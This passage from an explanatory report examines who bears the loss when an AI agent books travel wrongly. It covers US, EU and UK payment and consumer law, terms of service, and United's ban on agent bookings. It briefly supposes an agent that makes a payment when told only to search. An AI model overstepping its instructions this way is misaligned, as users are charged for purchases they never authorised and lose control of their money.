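The record would probably matter a lot in a claim. If it contains 15 May and the agent books a hotel in Budapest from 14 May, the mistake is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove if the model wrongly recorded 14 May and the couple approved it. A requirement such as "quiet" is also difficult, because the cardholder and the company may disagree about whether a room qualifies.

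Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, argues that agents will improve and that confident customers will spend more. His argument is plausible at a 1% error rate, where the holiday's expected loss of €13.06 is 0.6% of its €2,176 price, since American Express typically charges US sellers 2–3% of each sale. At a 5% error rate, the loss would be 3% of the price, enough to use up the whole fee. The promise also costs American Express little while few people use it. Gebb told Fortune that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as actual purchases.

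### US law on mistakes and unauthorised payments

American law usually treats a purchase by someone's software as that person's own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

Section 10 of the act lets an individual avoid the effects of a mistake made while dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms of service.

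The couple might struggle to use section 10 for the Budapest hotel. It covers errors by an individual, and a court might not count a mistake by their agent as one. Most booking sites also show the dates and ask for confirmation before payment, which probably counts as an opportunity to correct the error, even if only the agent received the page. The couple would have a better argument if the agent had used a direct connection that accepted the order in one call, without a preview. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to require a preview and a confirmation, as Ramp does. Where section 10 doesn't apply, ordinary contract law on mistakes does, but it seldom helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to notice the problem.

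Rules on unauthorised payments may not help much either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who gives an agent a card has given it some authority, so the bank can argue that booking the wrong hotel was an authorised purchase. A debit card payment by a person to whom the customer gave the card generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to use it. Lawmakers wrote these rules for human card users, and it is unclear how they apply to an agent that makes a payment when told only to search.

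### The EU and the UK

Under European payment law, who bears the loss also depends on whether the customer consented. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment is authorised if the customer approved it in the way agreed with the bank, even if the hotel is booked for the wrong night. Under a separate rule, a customer who approved a payment to a seller without knowing the exact amount can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A couple who signed a limit of €2,400 would struggle to argue that a charge within that limit was unexpected.

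Online sellers must let customers find and correct input errors before they order. In the UK, a customer can generally cancel the contract if the seller didn't let them do this, a rule similar to section 10. The 14-day right to cancel many online purchases doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates, and it generally doesn't cover flights or train tickets.

The strongest protection may come from package-travel law. Under the EU's 2015 directive, a company that agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during booking, unless the traveller or extraordinary circumstances caused them. UK law has a similar rule. Flights and hotels from one company can form a package if the traveller selects them together before agreeing to pay. The agent's company could therefore be liable for a booking error if the traveller approves the whole holiday on a single page, but might not be if the agent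 makes six separate purchases from six sellers. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but they don't cover a purely financial loss such as a wasted hotel payment.

### What the terms of service may exclude

Who pays for a mistake also depends heavily on the contract between the user and the company that runs the agent. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's guide, describes a hypothetical traveller who is flying to Rome and wants a hotel in Naples. The agent books a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida. The hotel, the booking platform and the AI company could each blame another party, or blame the traveller for an ambiguous request.

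Terms of service often make the user responsible for checking confirmations and limit the company's liability to what the user paid for the service, which may be nothing if the service is free. Some companies state in their terms that the agent is only a tool with no authority to act for them. Morgan Lewis notes that courts may also consider how the service works and what the company promised. In the United States, consumer protection law still applies when an AI model's output is misleading, for example about the total price or cancellation terms. A disclaimer is less convincing if the company advertises hands-free booking and then requires the user to check every detail.

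A refund clause may not cover the full loss. If the hotel in Naples cost $400 and a replacement on the night costs $1,200, a refund still leaves the traveller paying $800 more than planned. Before relying on an agent, users should find out whether its terms cover replacement bookings, how quickly they must report a mistake, and whether approving a confirmation without reading it rules out a claim.

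### United's ban

Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. United's ban on bookings by third-party agents, which began on 11 November 2026, was the first by a major US airline. In a statement quoted in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026), United said that customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose sensitive information, and that the agent may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. United also said that agents could break federal safety rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm their bags contain no banned items.

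United's ban on third-party AI bots booking flights covers travel agencies and comparison sites as well as its own website and app. Corry (2026), in *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights*, reports that travellers can still use AI to search for and compare flights, but a person must complete checkout and check-in. United can cancel a booking without notice if it breaks the rule, though it will honour bookings made before 11 November.

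United's contract defines AI agents to include those whose actions a person supervises or approves; the definition applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions" (quoted in Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). So an agent that fills in the form and leaves the user to press "pay" might still break the rule. Schlappig doubts that protecting customers is United's real motive, and warns that the broad wording could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

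Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt, who suggested a commercial reason for the ban. United already depends on Google, comparison sites and online travel agencies to reach customers, and may not want another powerful company between it and them. Searches also cost airlines money, and agents make many of them. Both explanations could be true. Restricted tokens and mandates would address the risk of unintended purchases, but not the cost of searches or the airline's wish to deal with customers directly. United's statement refers to "unauthorized" agents, so the airline could still approve some later.

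The danger for users is that an airline cancels their flights after the agent has bought the rest of the trip. If that happened to the Vienna flights, the couple could lose €666 on the Budapest hotel, trains and museum tickets, even if the airline refunded the €640 fare. The agent should check the airline's rules on agents before it buys anything. If the airline bans agents, the couple should buy the flights themselves before the agent books the rest.
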